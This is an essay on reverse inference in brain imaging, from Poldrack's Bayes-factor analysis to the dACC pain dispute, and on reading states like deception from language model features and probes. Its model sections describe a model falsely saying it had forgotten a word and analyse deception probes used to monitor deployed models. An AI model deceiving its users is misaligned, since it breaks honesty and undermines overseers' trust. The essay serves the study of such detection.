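# Reverse inference in brain imaging and in reading psychological states from language model activations

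## Inferring a mental process from brain activity, or from a model's activations

Reverse inference is reasoning backwards from activity inside a system to the mental process behind it. For example, a neuroscientist sees a brain region become active while a volunteer does a task, recalls that the same region was active in earlier studies of fear, and concludes that the volunteer was afraid. This reasoning was common in brain imaging by the mid-2000s, and in 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack published the analysis of it that later critics have mostly followed. People who study the insides of language models now face the same kind of inference. When activations associated with text about anger or lying appear while a model is writing an answer, researchers have to ask whether the model is angry or lying. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues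 (2026) argue that researchers on artificial networks face problems of inference that neuroscientists faced first, including the gap between finding information in a system and showing that the system uses it.

### What an fMRI study measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the activity of neurons indirectly. When neurons become more active, blood flow and blood oxygen rise around them, and the scanner detects the change in oxygen. It divides the brain into a grid of blocks called voxels, usually a few millimetres on a side, and takes one measurement of each voxel every second or so. A voxel contains many thousands of neurons, so the measurement is also coarse.

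One such number means little by itself, so researchers compare two tasks. Poldrack and Wagner, in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* (2004), describe an experiment by Otten and Rugg in which volunteers judged whether a word named something living and, in another condition, counted its syllables. Both tasks require reading a word and making a decision about it. Subtracting one set of images from the other should cancel the activity from these shared steps and leave the activity specific to thinking about meaning. The front part of a region in the left prefrontal cortex was more active during the living-or-not judgments. However, two tasks nearly always differ in more ways than the experimenter had in mind, so the subtraction may not isolate the intended process.

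The usual analysis runs a separate statistical test at every voxel and colours in those that pass a threshold, which produces the familiar bright blobs on a grey brain. A brain activation is thus a statistically detected rise in the signal in one condition over another, so the blobs may move if the comparison task changes. A voxel that fails the test and stays grey may still have been active, as Henson (2006) points out in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*.

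### Forward and reverse inference

Experiments like Otten and Rugg's use forward inference, which goes from a known task to the brain activity that accompanies it. For example, a researcher makes volunteers anxious and scans them to find what anxiety looks like in the brain. Reverse inference goes from brain activity to a mental state, as when the researcher sees that same pattern in someone new and concludes that the person is anxious.

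Henson uses "forward inference" more narrowly, for using patterns of brain activity to decide between two theories. On one theory of memory, recognising a word depends only on the strength of the memory. A rival theory proposes two processes, recollecting the occasion and merely finding the word familiar. Henson's group scanned 11 volunteers and found one region that was more active for words people said they remembered, and another, in the right frontal cortex, that was more active for words they said they just knew. This difference counts against the single-process theory regardless of which regions show it, but it doesn't establish that activity in the right frontal region reflects familiarity. In a second experiment, the group found that this region was most active when people were unsure of their answer, whether or not they had seen the word before.

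Putting the label on the region and then reading it back off is what Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), found throughout the discussion sections of imaging papers. The reasoning has three steps:

1. In this study, brain region Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, region Z was active when mental process X was presumably at work.
3. So process X was at work during task A.

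One of Poldrack's examples comes from economics. In *The neural basis of altruistic punishment*, de Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues (2004) studied why people pay to punish a cheat they will never meet again. Player A could give 10 money units to an anonymous player B. The experimenters quadrupled the gift, which brought B's total to 50 units including the 10 B already had, and B could then return half or keep everything. If B kept everything, A had a minute to decide on a punishment while a PET scanner tracked blood flow in A's brain using a radioactive tracer. In one condition the punishment took real money from B; in another it was only symbolic. The dorsal striatum, a deep brain structure with a well-documented role in reward, was more active when the punishment was real, and the team took this activity to reflect the satisfaction that A expected from punishing.

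This reverse inference is stronger than most. De Quervain and colleagues named the region before they scanned anyone, and their questionnaires showed that players wanted to punish a B who had cheated on purpose. Eleven of the 14 men analyzed punished as hard as they could when it was free. Among those eleven, the men with more striatal activity went on to spend more on punishment when they had to pay for it. But nobody measured satisfaction, which was inferred from earlier studies in which the striatum had responded to money, cocaine or nicotine.

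Poldrack's other example has much less supporting evidence. In *Pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine*, Ferris, Kulkarni and colleagues (2005) scanned mother rats while their pups suckled and compared them with mother rats given cocaine. Suckling activated the mothers' dopamine reward system, whereas cocaine suppressed it, although cocaine activated it in virgin females. The title is based on this difference between suckling and cocaine in mothers, which supports it only to the extent that more signal in the striatum means more reward. Letting a mother choose between her pups and the drug would test the claim directly.

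### Why the argument is invalid, and what is left of it

Poldrack identifies the fallacy in reverse inference as affirming the consequent. The earlier studies support the claim that if process X is at work, region Z is active. It doesn't follow that X is at work whenever Z is active, because other processes may activate Z too. For example, pain, effort or a loud noise may activate the same region as fear. The inference would be valid if Z were active when, and only when, X was at work. Poldrack and Wagner had already conceded this in a 2004 article defending reverse inference, and added that few researchers would claim that the regions in question meet this condition.

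The premise is also uncertain, which is why it needs the word "presumably". The earlier researchers gave people a task and assumed that it engaged process X and little else, without observing X either. For example, researchers long treated activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the brain, as a sign of mental conflict because the region was active during tasks that produced conflict. *When fixing problems kills personal development* (2023) recounts that researchers later found that effort activates the same region even without conflict.

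Reverse inference can be useful even though it is logically invalid. Doctors reason in a similar way from symptoms to diseases, and the philosopher C. S. Peirce called arguing from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it "abduction". Poldrack accepts reverse inference as abduction. He treats its strength as a matter of probability that depends mainly on selectivity, which is how much more often the region is active when the process is present than when it is absent. *When fixing problems kills personal development* criticizes some researchers for taking Poldrack to have shown that every reverse inference is worthless, a much stronger claim than his 2006 article makes.

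The weak form reached a large public in October 2011, when the New York Times printed the marketing writer Martin Lindstrom's opinion piece "You Love Your iPhone, Literally". Lindstrom and a neuromarketing firm had played the sound and video of a ringing iPhone to 16 people aged 18 to 25 in an fMRI scanner. The insular cortex, or insula, responded. Lindstrom associated it with "feelings of love and compassion" and concluded that the subjects loved their phones. Neuroscientists replied in a letter, which Poldrack's *NYT Letter to the Editor* (2011) reprints in full. According to Scientific American's *Suspect Science*, 45 neuroscientists signed the published version. They wrote that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies, and that in studies of decision making it is more often associated with negative emotions than with positive ones.

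Lindstrom's premise linking the insula to love was shaky, apart from the flaw in his logic. In *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*, Yarkoni (2011) quotes Poldrack as noting that the well-known imaging studies of romantic love had not found activity in the insula. A more likely explanation of Lindstrom's result, which Yarkoni gives, is that a sudden sound or picture draws attention, and almost anything that draws attention activates the insula.

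### What there is to read inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. It processes the text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers are the model's activations, and researchers with access to the model can read them exactly. The term means something different in brain imaging, where an activation is a difference between two conditions that has passed a statistical test.

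A unit's activation is easier to measure than to interpret. Single units in a network tend to respond to several unrelated things, according to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Most researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a fixed set of proportions across many units, that researchers treat as representing one concept. The further the activations extend in that direction, the more active the feature is. A network may have room for more features than units, as long as only a few features are active at a time.

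A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes the model's activations at one layer, a vector x, and rewrites them as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a learned direction, each f is a number, zero or above, for how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the f's, so nearly all of them are zero for any given token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) made the method widely known. It studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then the mid-sized model from the AI company Anthropic. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The information an autoencoder leaves out can matter a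 good deal. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which researchers replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature autoencoder. The model's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a property, such as whether a statement is true or false or whether a passage is angry or calm, and then trains a simple classifier to detect it from the activations alone. The simplest version subtracts the activations on one set of examples from the activations on another. This is the same arithmetic as an fMRI contrast and has the same weakness, since the two sets may also differ in other ways. A probe can also pick up a correlation that the network itself never uses, which is one of several known failures that *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) lists.

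Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, and observing how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and the model replied that it had. This was untrue, because a network of this kind cannot delete part of its input on request. A feature the team labelled "internal conflicts and dilemmas" was active just before the reply. When they set this feature to twice its highest recorded value, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

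### The same three steps for a model

Poldrack's schema needs few changes to fit a case like this:

1. While the model writes this answer, feature F is active.
2. On other texts, F was active when the text was about deception.
3. So the model is deceiving its user.

This affirms the consequent, as the argument about the striatum does, because F may be active for many reasons besides deception. But the model version would have a further problem even if F were active only on text about deception. The same selectivity in a brain region would make the argument valid, because the earlier volunteers were themselves in the state that gave the region its label. A feature gets its label from texts, most of which describe people rather than the model itself, so a perfectly selective F would show at most that the text the model is reading or writing has to do with deception.

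### Three claims that a label can make

A feature label such as "deception" can therefore stand for three different claims. A user might paste in a chapter of a detective novel in which the butler lies to the inspector, and ask for a summary. The model might write an accurate summary while the deception feature is active throughout.

The *topic claim*, that the text is about deception, is true here. Lists of strongly activating texts support this claim best, but it can still fail if the feature responds to a word rather than to what the word names. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) tests for this with 96 short clinical vignettes that convey an emotion without naming it. In six models, the activations still separated emotional passages from others perfectly. Sorting the passages into eight emotions was 1 to 7 per cent less accurate than with the emotion words present, and the loss was smaller in larger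 models. The models evidently encode more than vocabulary, but the emotions are those of the people in the vignettes.

The *attribution claim* is that the model assigns deception to a particular character or speaker, in this case to the butler and not the inspector. Showing that a feature responds to the topic of deception is not enough to support this claim. A feature that was equally active whichever of the two was lying would track only the topic.

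The *state claim* is that the system itself is deceiving someone. It is false in the example, because the summary is accurate and the user has not been misled. Templeton and colleagues stress this distinction for their own features, separating knowledge about lies from the capacity to lie and from actual lying. They also asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions such as "How do you feel?" and set aside features that a question about the weather also activated. The remaining features included ones for ghosts and souls, for being trapped, for an artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, and for people who answer "I'm fine" without meaning it. A reader who reasoned as Lindstrom did could draw alarming conclusions from that list. The team offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that a model may need a feature for emotions in order to tell a user that it has none.

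A state that a model attributes to a character is hardest to tell apart from the model's own state when that character is the assistant. Chat models answer in the role of a helpful AI, and according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), their training pushes them to act like a character with human-like traits. This role is partly separable from the network that plays it. When Templeton and colleagues set a feature for the assistant role to a strongly negative value and asked the model who it was, it answered that it was a person. Similarly, if a user pastes in an old conversation in which another assistant lied, a feature that marks "the assistant is lying" could be active on every line while the model reading the conversation deceives no one. The study that Anthropic was summarising, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues' *Emotion Concepts and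 their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), uses "emotion concepts" in its title, which is a weaker claim than "emotions" would be.

A one-word label also leaves out the structure of a claim about a psychological state. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system might be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Identifying the complete proposition is still not enough, because a system can hold it as a belief, a goal or a supposition, and these lead to very different behaviour. A claim that a model is deceiving a user has to specify at least what the model represents as true, what it is telling the user instead, and that the mismatch is helping to produce the answer and is not a simple mistake. Finding that a feature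 labelled "deception" is active does not establish any of these.

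## How strongly an activation supports the inference

Activity in a brain region makes a mental process more probable by an amount that depends on the region's selectivity for that process and on how likely the process was before anyone looked at the scan. Bayes' rule combines these two factors.

Poldrack introduces the rule with rain and clouds. Suppose that out of 100 days, 30 are cloudy and 20 are rainy, and that every rainy day is cloudy. The chance of clouds when it rains is then 100 per cent, but the chance of rain when it is cloudy is only 20 in 30, or 67 per cent. Forward inference gives the equivalent of the first figure, while reverse inference requires the equivalent of the second.

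### Bayes' rule for a brain region

Let X stand for "the process is at work" and Z for "the region is active", and let P(X | Z) be the probability of X given Z. The probability that X and Z are both true equals P(X | Z) × P(Z), and it also equals P(Z | X) × P(X). The same holds for "not X", which gives two equations:

P(X | Z) × P(Z) = P(Z | X) × P(X)

P(not X | Z) × P(Z) = P(Z | not X) × P(not X)

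Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(Z):

P(X | Z) / P(not X | Z) = [P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)] × [P(X) / P(not X)]

The last bracket contains the prior odds, and the one before it contains the Bayes factor, the number by which the observation multiplies those odds. The left side is the posterior odds, which convert back into a posterior probability. The prior is the probability that the process is at work before the activity is taken into account. A prior of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. In the weather example, clouds appear on all 20 rainy days and on 10 of the 80 dry ones, so the Bayes factor is 1 divided by 0.125, or 8. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 4 by 8 gives posterior odds of 2 to 1, which convert to the same 67 per cent.

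The Bayes factor measures selectivity. If a region is active in 90 per cent of fear studies and in 90 per cent of all other studies, the factor is 1 and the activity provides no evidence about fear, even though fear reliably produces it. Poldrack follows the statistician Harold Jeffreys's convention, in which a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong.

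### Broca's area

Poldrack tried the calculation on the familiar claim that activity in Broca's area means a person is using language. Broca's area is a region of the left frontal lobe that neurologists have long associated with speech. He used BrainMap, a database that codes each experimental comparison by the kind of mental activity under study. In September 2005 it held 3,222 comparisons from 749 papers. He counted the comparisons with activity inside a cube 20 mm wide, drawn around a point that an earlier experiment had found active for both the sound and the meaning of words.

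| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The area was active in 19.1 per cent of the language comparisons and 8.5 per cent of the others. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these, about 2.3, which counts as weak evidence. If the prior probability of language was 0.5, the odds rise from 1 to 2.3 and the posterior probability is 0.69.

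A prior of 0.5 is generous, though, because only 869 of the 3,222 comparisons (27 per cent) involved language. With that share as the prior, the posterior falls to 0.45, which matches the table: 166 of the 365 comparisons that activated the area were about language. So if we knew only that a comparison in the database had activated this language area, it would be more likely than not that the comparison wasn't about language.

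Poldrack points out that the prior depends on the task. If volunteers are listening to sentences, language processing is almost certain before the scan, so the activity adds very little. Researchers usually turn to reverse inference when the task does not directly manipulate the process, and then the prior is low. With a prior of 0.1, activity in the cube raises the probability of language processing to only 0.2.

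A lack of activity is even weaker evidence. Four out of five language comparisons showed no significant activity in the cube, so finding none lowers the probability of language only from 0.5 to 0.47.

The size of the region matters too. Poldrack repeated the count with cubes of different widths around the same point:

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 |
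| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.69 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 |

A larger cube includes more tissue that responds to other things. Researchers often equate Broca's area with a fold of cortex with roughly the volume of a 28 mm cube, so a report that Broca's area was active probably has a Bayes factor of around 2. The smallest cube gave a higher figure, but that figure is based on fewer activations, and Poldrack had centred the cube on a point already known to respond to language. A 4 mm cube elsewhere in the same fold might give a lower one.

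All these numbers describe the literature, not brains in general. They depend on which experiments people ran, which results they reported, and how the database's rather coarse codes sorted them.

### A fallacy or weak evidence

People can accept the figure of 2.3 whether they call reverse inference a fallacy or evidence. They have since disagreed about which probabilities to calculate and how researchers may use the result.

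*Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, a review of this debate by Calzavarini and Cevolani, describes two ways of changing Poldrack's calculation. One, proposed by Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan and later by Florian Hutzler, makes every probability in the formula conditional on the task. Poldrack had done this only for the prior. Some of the 199 activations outside language may come from tasks, such as finger tapping, that are irrelevant to a volunteer who is lying still and looking at words. Leaving those tasks out could raise the Bayes factor considerably, or lower it if the remaining tasks activate the area more often than the discarded ones did. Either way, the new figure would suit the experiment better but rest on fewer studies.

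Edouard Machery proposed dropping the prior. On this "likelihoodist" view, a researcher asks only how much more probable the activity is under one hypothesis than under another. This avoids guessing how likely the process was beforehand, which is the least certain number in the calculation. The Broca's area data favour language by 2.3 to 1 whatever the prior is, but without a prior nobody can say whether the volunteer was probably using language, which is what most people want to know. The comparison also works best against a specific alternative, such as music. "Not language" covers everything else in the database, so the probability of activation under that hypothesis changes with the mixture of studies.

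Calzavarini and Cevolani propose distinguishing two uses of reverse inference. In *weak* reverse inference, activity suggests a hypothesis worth testing, while in *strong* reverse inference, the researcher accepts the hypothesis as the best available explanation. They complain that criticism of the strong form has unfairly discredited the weak one. One of their examples is a 2016 study by Pauli and colleagues of the striatum, the region that featured in the altruistic punishment experiment. For each of five zones, Pauli's group calculated how much more often studies reported activity there if they used a particular psychological term. As expected, one zone was associated with rewards and craving. Another, the posterior caudate, was associated with working memory and arithmetic, which researchers had usually assigned to the cortex. This association is a good reason to run an experiment on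 arithmetic and the caudate.

Reverse inference needs less evidence when it is used to suggest an experiment than when it is used to state a conclusion. A modest Bayes factor may be enough to justify a follow-up experiment, because a false lead wastes only that experiment. Telling newspaper readers that people love their phones requires a high posterior probability, which Lindstrom's evidence did not come close to providing.

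Calzavarini and Cevolani also note that neuroscientists use two measures of the strength of a reverse inference without discussing how they relate. Some rank hypotheses by posterior probability and others by Bayes factor, and the rankings can disagree. For example, brain activity may strongly support a rare process that is still improbable, when the most probable explanation remains a common process that the activity hardly favours.

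### Using behaviour to raise the prior

Experimenters cannot change how selective a region is, but Poldrack suggests they can raise the prior by choosing a suitable task or collecting behavioural evidence. His example is a 2001 study of moral judgment by Joshua Greene and colleagues.

Greene's group gave people dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. In the best-known "impersonal" case, the participant can pull a lever that diverts a runaway train onto a track with one workman on it. In the "personal" version, the participant has to push a very large man off a footbridge into the train's path. People approve of pulling the lever more often than pushing the man, and the group suspected that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes an emotional reaction. In the scanner, the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus were more active during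 personal dilemmas. Researchers at the time associated these regions with emotion, so the group concluded that personal dilemmas engage emotion more.

So far this is ordinary reverse inference, but the group had also predicted that anyone who approved of the push would answer slowly, because they would have to overcome an emotional reaction. People did take longer to call a personal killing "appropriate" than "inappropriate", and the pattern reversed for impersonal dilemmas.

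The response times are a second observation with their own Bayes factor. Suppose the prior for emotion is 0.3 and activity in these regions has a Bayes factor of 2.3, the same as Poldrack's cube. The scan alone raises the probability to about 0.5. If slow answers are three times as likely when emotion is involved as when it isn't, the two observations together raise it to about 0.75. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the observations are independent given whether emotion is involved. If personal dilemmas were harder to think about, for example, the difficulty might both slow people down and change the scan, and multiplying would count the same cause twice.

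Poldrack adds that inferences from behaviour suffer from the same problem as inferences from scans, and later critics have attacked the inferences from behaviour. According to Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Greene's group decided in advance which answer went against emotion and never tested whether it did. A participant may hesitate over the push for other reasons, such as doubting that one man's body would stop a train. Quinlan and Cohen also point out that the scans differed by scenario and not by response, so the group had no imaging evidence that approving and refusing engaged different regions. The scans therefore provide little evidence about whether emotion leads people to refuse, and the slow answers support the emotional interpretation less than Poldrack's use of them suggests.

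Behavioural evidence is still worth having, because without it researchers tend to interpret an activation from the task alone. Cao and Reimann (2020), in *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, reviewed more than 50 imaging studies of shoppers, brands and advertising, and recommend checking reverse inferences against questionnaires, behaviour and large collections of earlier studies. In the work they summarise, researchers interpreted insula activity as a sign of expected loss in a study of prices, reward in a study of product choice, empathic concern in a study of salespeople, and partly as a sign of interpersonal love in a study of favourite brands. Since the same region was read in so many ways, each team's interpretation must have come mostly from what it already believed about its task.

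### Neurosynth and the claim about pain

Poldrack's count covered one region and one broad category. In 2011 Tal Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues released Neurosynth, which automates the procedure for the whole brain. The software extracts brain coordinates and each article's frequent words from published imaging articles. For each voxel and word, it compares how often studies that use the word report activity at that voxel with how often other studies do. By default, it converts the comparison into a posterior probability using a prior of 0.5 for every word.

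The best-known argument over Neurosynth concerns the dorsal (upper) part of the anterior cingulate cortex (dACC). Studies of pain, conflict, working memory, emotion and many other processes report activity there. Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, blamed the resulting disagreement about the region on forward inference. They argued that researchers had shown that the process they studied activated the dACC, but few had asked which process dACC activity implied. They used Neurosynth, which then held 10,903 studies, to address that question.

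The forward maps confirmed that many processes activate the dACC. On the reverse maps, nearly all of them disappeared except "pain", "painful" and "noxious". Lieberman and Eisenberger then compared four words at eight evenly spaced points along the region: "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience" (how much something stands out and draws attention). "Pain" was significantly associated with activation at seven points and "conflict" at one, while "executive" and "salience" were not significant at any. Among all the psychological words in the database, "pain" ranked first at six of the eight points. They concluded that pain best explained what the region does.

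In 2003 the same two researchers had scanned people who were being left out of a game, in a study that helped make the dACC famous. They found activity that they placed in the dACC, and concluded that social pain shares its basic mechanisms with physical pain. This was a reverse inference, and it would be much stronger if the dACC were selective for pain.

### The objections

Yarkoni rejected the conclusion in two blog posts. In the first, *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015), he objected to the choice of terms compared with pain. Neurosynth can rank more than 3,000 terms, but the main comparison used only three alternatives. It left out fear, reward and the control of bodily functions such as heart rate, all of which other researchers had linked to the dACC. When Yarkoni mapped these terms, each showed significant associations within the region.

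A more technical objection is that Lieberman and Eisenberger compared words by their z-scores. A z-score measures how surprising the observed association would be if there were really none, so it grows with the number of studies as well as with the strength of the association. Yarkoni compares this to judging treatments for depression by their p-values. A drug trial with 3,000 patients may produce a smaller p-value than a trial of talking therapy with 100, even if the therapy works better. Lieberman and Eisenberger had chosen z-scores because rare words can produce inflated posterior probabilities by chance. Yarkoni accepts this, but replies that when there is too little data, researchers should wait for more.

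The second post, Yarkoni's *Still not selective*, shows how much the probability of pain given activity depends on the prior. The word "pain" appears in about 3.5 per cent of the studies in Neurosynth. With that as the prior, the probability that a study mentions pain, given activity in the dACC, is 10 per cent or lower across most of the region. With Neurosynth's default prior of 50 per cent, the map for pain shows values of 70 to 90 per cent. The evidence is the same in both cases. For example, a Bayes factor of 3 raises a prior of 3.5 per cent to about 10 per cent and a prior of 50 per cent to 75 per cent. Yarkoni's team chose the even prior so that users could compare common and rare words, and Yarkoni says it isn't realistic. The 3.5 per cent prior is probably unrealistic too, because the share of articles about pain reflects what scientists study, not how often people are in pain.

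The frequencies also change how the terms rank. "Motor" appears in about 18 per cent of studies. Its z-scores are lower than those for "pain" in most of the dACC, but with realistic frequencies its posterior probability is well above that for "pain". A study that reports activity in the dACC is therefore more likely to be about movement than pain.

Words are also an imperfect guide to mental states, as Lieberman and Eisenberger acknowledged. Yarkoni adds a less obvious bias, which is that researchers can easily cause real pain in a scanner, whereas most "emotional" experiments show people unpleasant pictures that barely upset them. Even if the dACC responded equally to pain and emotion of equal strength, it would be active more often in pain studies than in emotion studies.

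In a 2016 letter to the journal, *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager and nine colleagues, including Atlas, Poldrack and Yarkoni, argued against the claim. To avoid relying on word counts, they read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that had reported activity within 8 mm of one of the seven points said to be selective for pain. Of these studies, 12 per cent were about pain, half were about cognition, and 20 per cent were about social and emotional processes. A later review, *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, gives a finer breakdown, including 19 per cent for attention, 12 per cent each for emotion and memory, and 8 per cent for language. Wager and colleagues also cited recordings from individual neurons, in which only a small minority of dACC cells responded to pain. They doubted that any single word could describe a region with about 550 million neurons.

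### The replies, and who was right

Lieberman and Eisenberger used Lieberman's blog to reply to Yarkoni's first post, and Yarkoni quotes the reply at length. They said they had never meant that only pain activates the dACC. By "selective" they meant that pain was a more reliable source of dACC activity than the other terms of interest, and they would have been just as happy with "preferentially activated" in the title. They had left out fear because they regarded fear, anxiety and pain as related forms of distress, and because many fear experiments use electric shocks. They wanted to refute theories that explained pain away as mere conflict or salience.

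This reply weakens the claim that the dACC is selective for pain. If a region counts as selective whenever it is more strongly associated with one process than with a few others that the researcher finds interesting, then the dACC is also selective for fear and for reward, given suitable comparisons. Yarkoni notes that the argument about shocks applies equally well in reverse, since pain usually frightens people. He proposes a stricter definition, under which a region is selective for a process if it is robustly associated with that process and only negligibly with every readily available alternative, and if the analysis includes the main functions that other researchers have proposed. The claim about pain does not meet this definition.

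Lieberman and colleagues also published a formal answer to the letter, *Reply to Wager et al*, whose subtitle calls for "posterior probabilities with fair priors". The demand has some merit. The critics' figure of 12 per cent is a posterior probability, and it shows that activity in the dACC is a poor sign that a study was about pain. It doesn't show that the region is unselective, because selectivity is measured by the Bayes factor and pain studies are a small part of the literature. If their true share is near the 3.5 per cent that the word count suggests, activity at this point makes pain more than three times as likely.

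However, the claim isn't supported even with equal priors. When every word has the same prior, ranking words by posterior probability gives the same order as ranking them by Bayes factor, and Yarkoni had ranked them this way in the first post. At one point in the dACC, "experiencing" had the highest posterior probability, at 86 per cent, followed by "pain" at 82 and "empathic" at 81. (Each word is a separate yes-or-no question, so the figures can add up to more than 100 per cent.) At another point, "aversive", "anxiety disorders" and "conditioned" ranked highest, and "pain" was some way below them. Some of these words are rare and their scores are noisy, as Lieberman and Eisenberger had warned. But Yarkoni also compared pain directly with other common topics. The dACC was active more often in studies of pain than in studies of emotion or touch, but there was no clear difference between pain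 and salience, fear or bodily control.

Parts of the dACC, especially towards the back, do respond preferentially in studies of pain, and Yarkoni accepts this weaker claim. He also grants that neither conflict nor salience can explain everything the region does. Calzavarini and Cevolani think he goes too far when he says that activity in the dACC entitles a researcher to conclude "almost nothing" about pain, because the field has not settled how to compare rival explanations. But the original claim fails by either of the usual measures, because pain isn't the most probable explanation of activity in the region and, in much of the region, isn't the explanation that the activity supports most strongly.

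Lieberman and Eisenberger observed that many researchers mislabel a neighbouring motor area as the dACC, and that Yarkoni's own 2011 paper did so. Yarkoni admitted the mistake, then looked up the coordinates from Lieberman and Eisenberger's 2003 study of social exclusion. Those coordinates were also in the motor area, at a point where Neurosynth shows no significant association with pain.

Neuroscientists still disagree about what the region does. One current theory is that it helps people choose how to respond to any kind of harm or error, whether from pain, threat or a difficult task. Yao, Liu and colleagues scanned 23 adults under all three conditions in 2025. Their paper, *Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Control in the Anterior Mid-Cingulate Cortex*, describes the evidence for this theory as limited.

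### A deception probe with a Bayes factor of 95

The same arithmetic applies to language models. In testing, a probe trained to detect deception might flag 95 per cent of deceptive answers and 1 per cent of honest ones. Its Bayes factor would then be 95, about forty times that of activity in Poldrack's cube and far into the range that Jeffreys called strong.

Now suppose that the model is in public use and that one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 honest answers, which is 999. Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are right, or about 9 per cent. The result depends heavily on how common deception is:

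| Share of answers that are deceptive | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

The first row shows a probe's performance on a test set with equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, which is convenient to build. Such a test set imposes a prior of 0.5, as Neurosynth does by default, and both make the inference look stronger than it would with a lower prior. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, the probe would need a Bayes factor of 999 for half of its flags to be right. At the same hit rate, it could flag no more than about one in 1,050 honest answers.

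A probe like this would still be useful for weak reverse inference. A reviewer who checked the 1,094 flagged answers would find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones without reading the other 98,906. But about ten in eleven flagged answers would not be deceptive, so a flag alone would not be enough to conclude that the model had lied.

If two probes made their mistakes independently, an answer flagged by both would be deceptive about 90 per cent of the time. But two probes trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, in which case the second flag adds little. Greene's response times have the same problem.

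### What is easier in a model, and what isn't

Selectivity is much easier to measure in a model than in a brain. Poldrack was limited to comparisons that other people had published, which gave him 365 activations. A researcher with access to a model can run a probe on a million honest answers and count the false alarms, without journals filtering the results. Samples this large are necessary if the false alarm rate has to be very low, because at a rate of one in 10,000, a million honest answers would produce only about 100 false alarms.

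The researcher can also include the rival explanations that Lieberman and Eisenberger left out. For a deception probe, these are honest answers likely to trigger it, such as plot summaries of detective novels, advice about fraud, or lines written for a villain. Suppose these make up 2 per cent of honest answers, and the probe flags 40 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the rest. The overall false alarm rate rises to almost 1.8 per cent, the Bayes factor falls from 95 to about 53, and the share of flags that are correct drops from 9 to 5 per cent. If the comparison includes only these honest answers, the factor is less than 2.4, no better than the one for Broca's area. Hutzler's advice to calculate everything for the task at hand is practical for a model because researchers can generate thousands of examples of almost any task.

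More text does not show how often a model deceives people in ordinary use. The share of answers the probe flags would show this only if the false alarm rate in use were exactly what it was in testing. At the tested rate, the probe flags 1 per cent of answers when none are deceptive and 1.094 per cent when one in 1,000 is. If the false alarm rate rises from 1 to 1.1 per cent because users are asking for slightly different things, a completely honest model will appear to deceive about once in every 1,000 answers. The base rate has to come from another source, such as a careful check of a random sample of answers against the facts and against what the model had been told. The sample has to be large when deception is rare, because at a rate of one in 1,000 a reviewer would expect to find only one case among 1,000 answers.

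The 95 per cent hit rate has a similar weakness, because someone must first decide which test answers were deceptive. The usual shortcut is to instruct a model to lie and label its replies as lies. Like Poldrack's second step, this treats a task as a proxy for the process it is meant to produce. Testing the probe on a million instructed lies would measure very precisely how well it detects instructed lies, but not how often it detects a model deceiving someone without being asked.

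## How regions and features get their labels

The calculations above assume that the labels are correct. Lieberman and Eisenberger could ask whether the dACC is selective for "pain" only because many authors had used that word to describe their experiments, and anyone who builds a deception probe has to decide which answers count as deceptive. If the label is wrong, a large Bayes factor shows only that the activity reliably accompanies something else. Neuroscientists mostly take their labels from the tasks they give people, while researchers who study language models often take them from a second language model, which reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description.

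### The search for an agreed list

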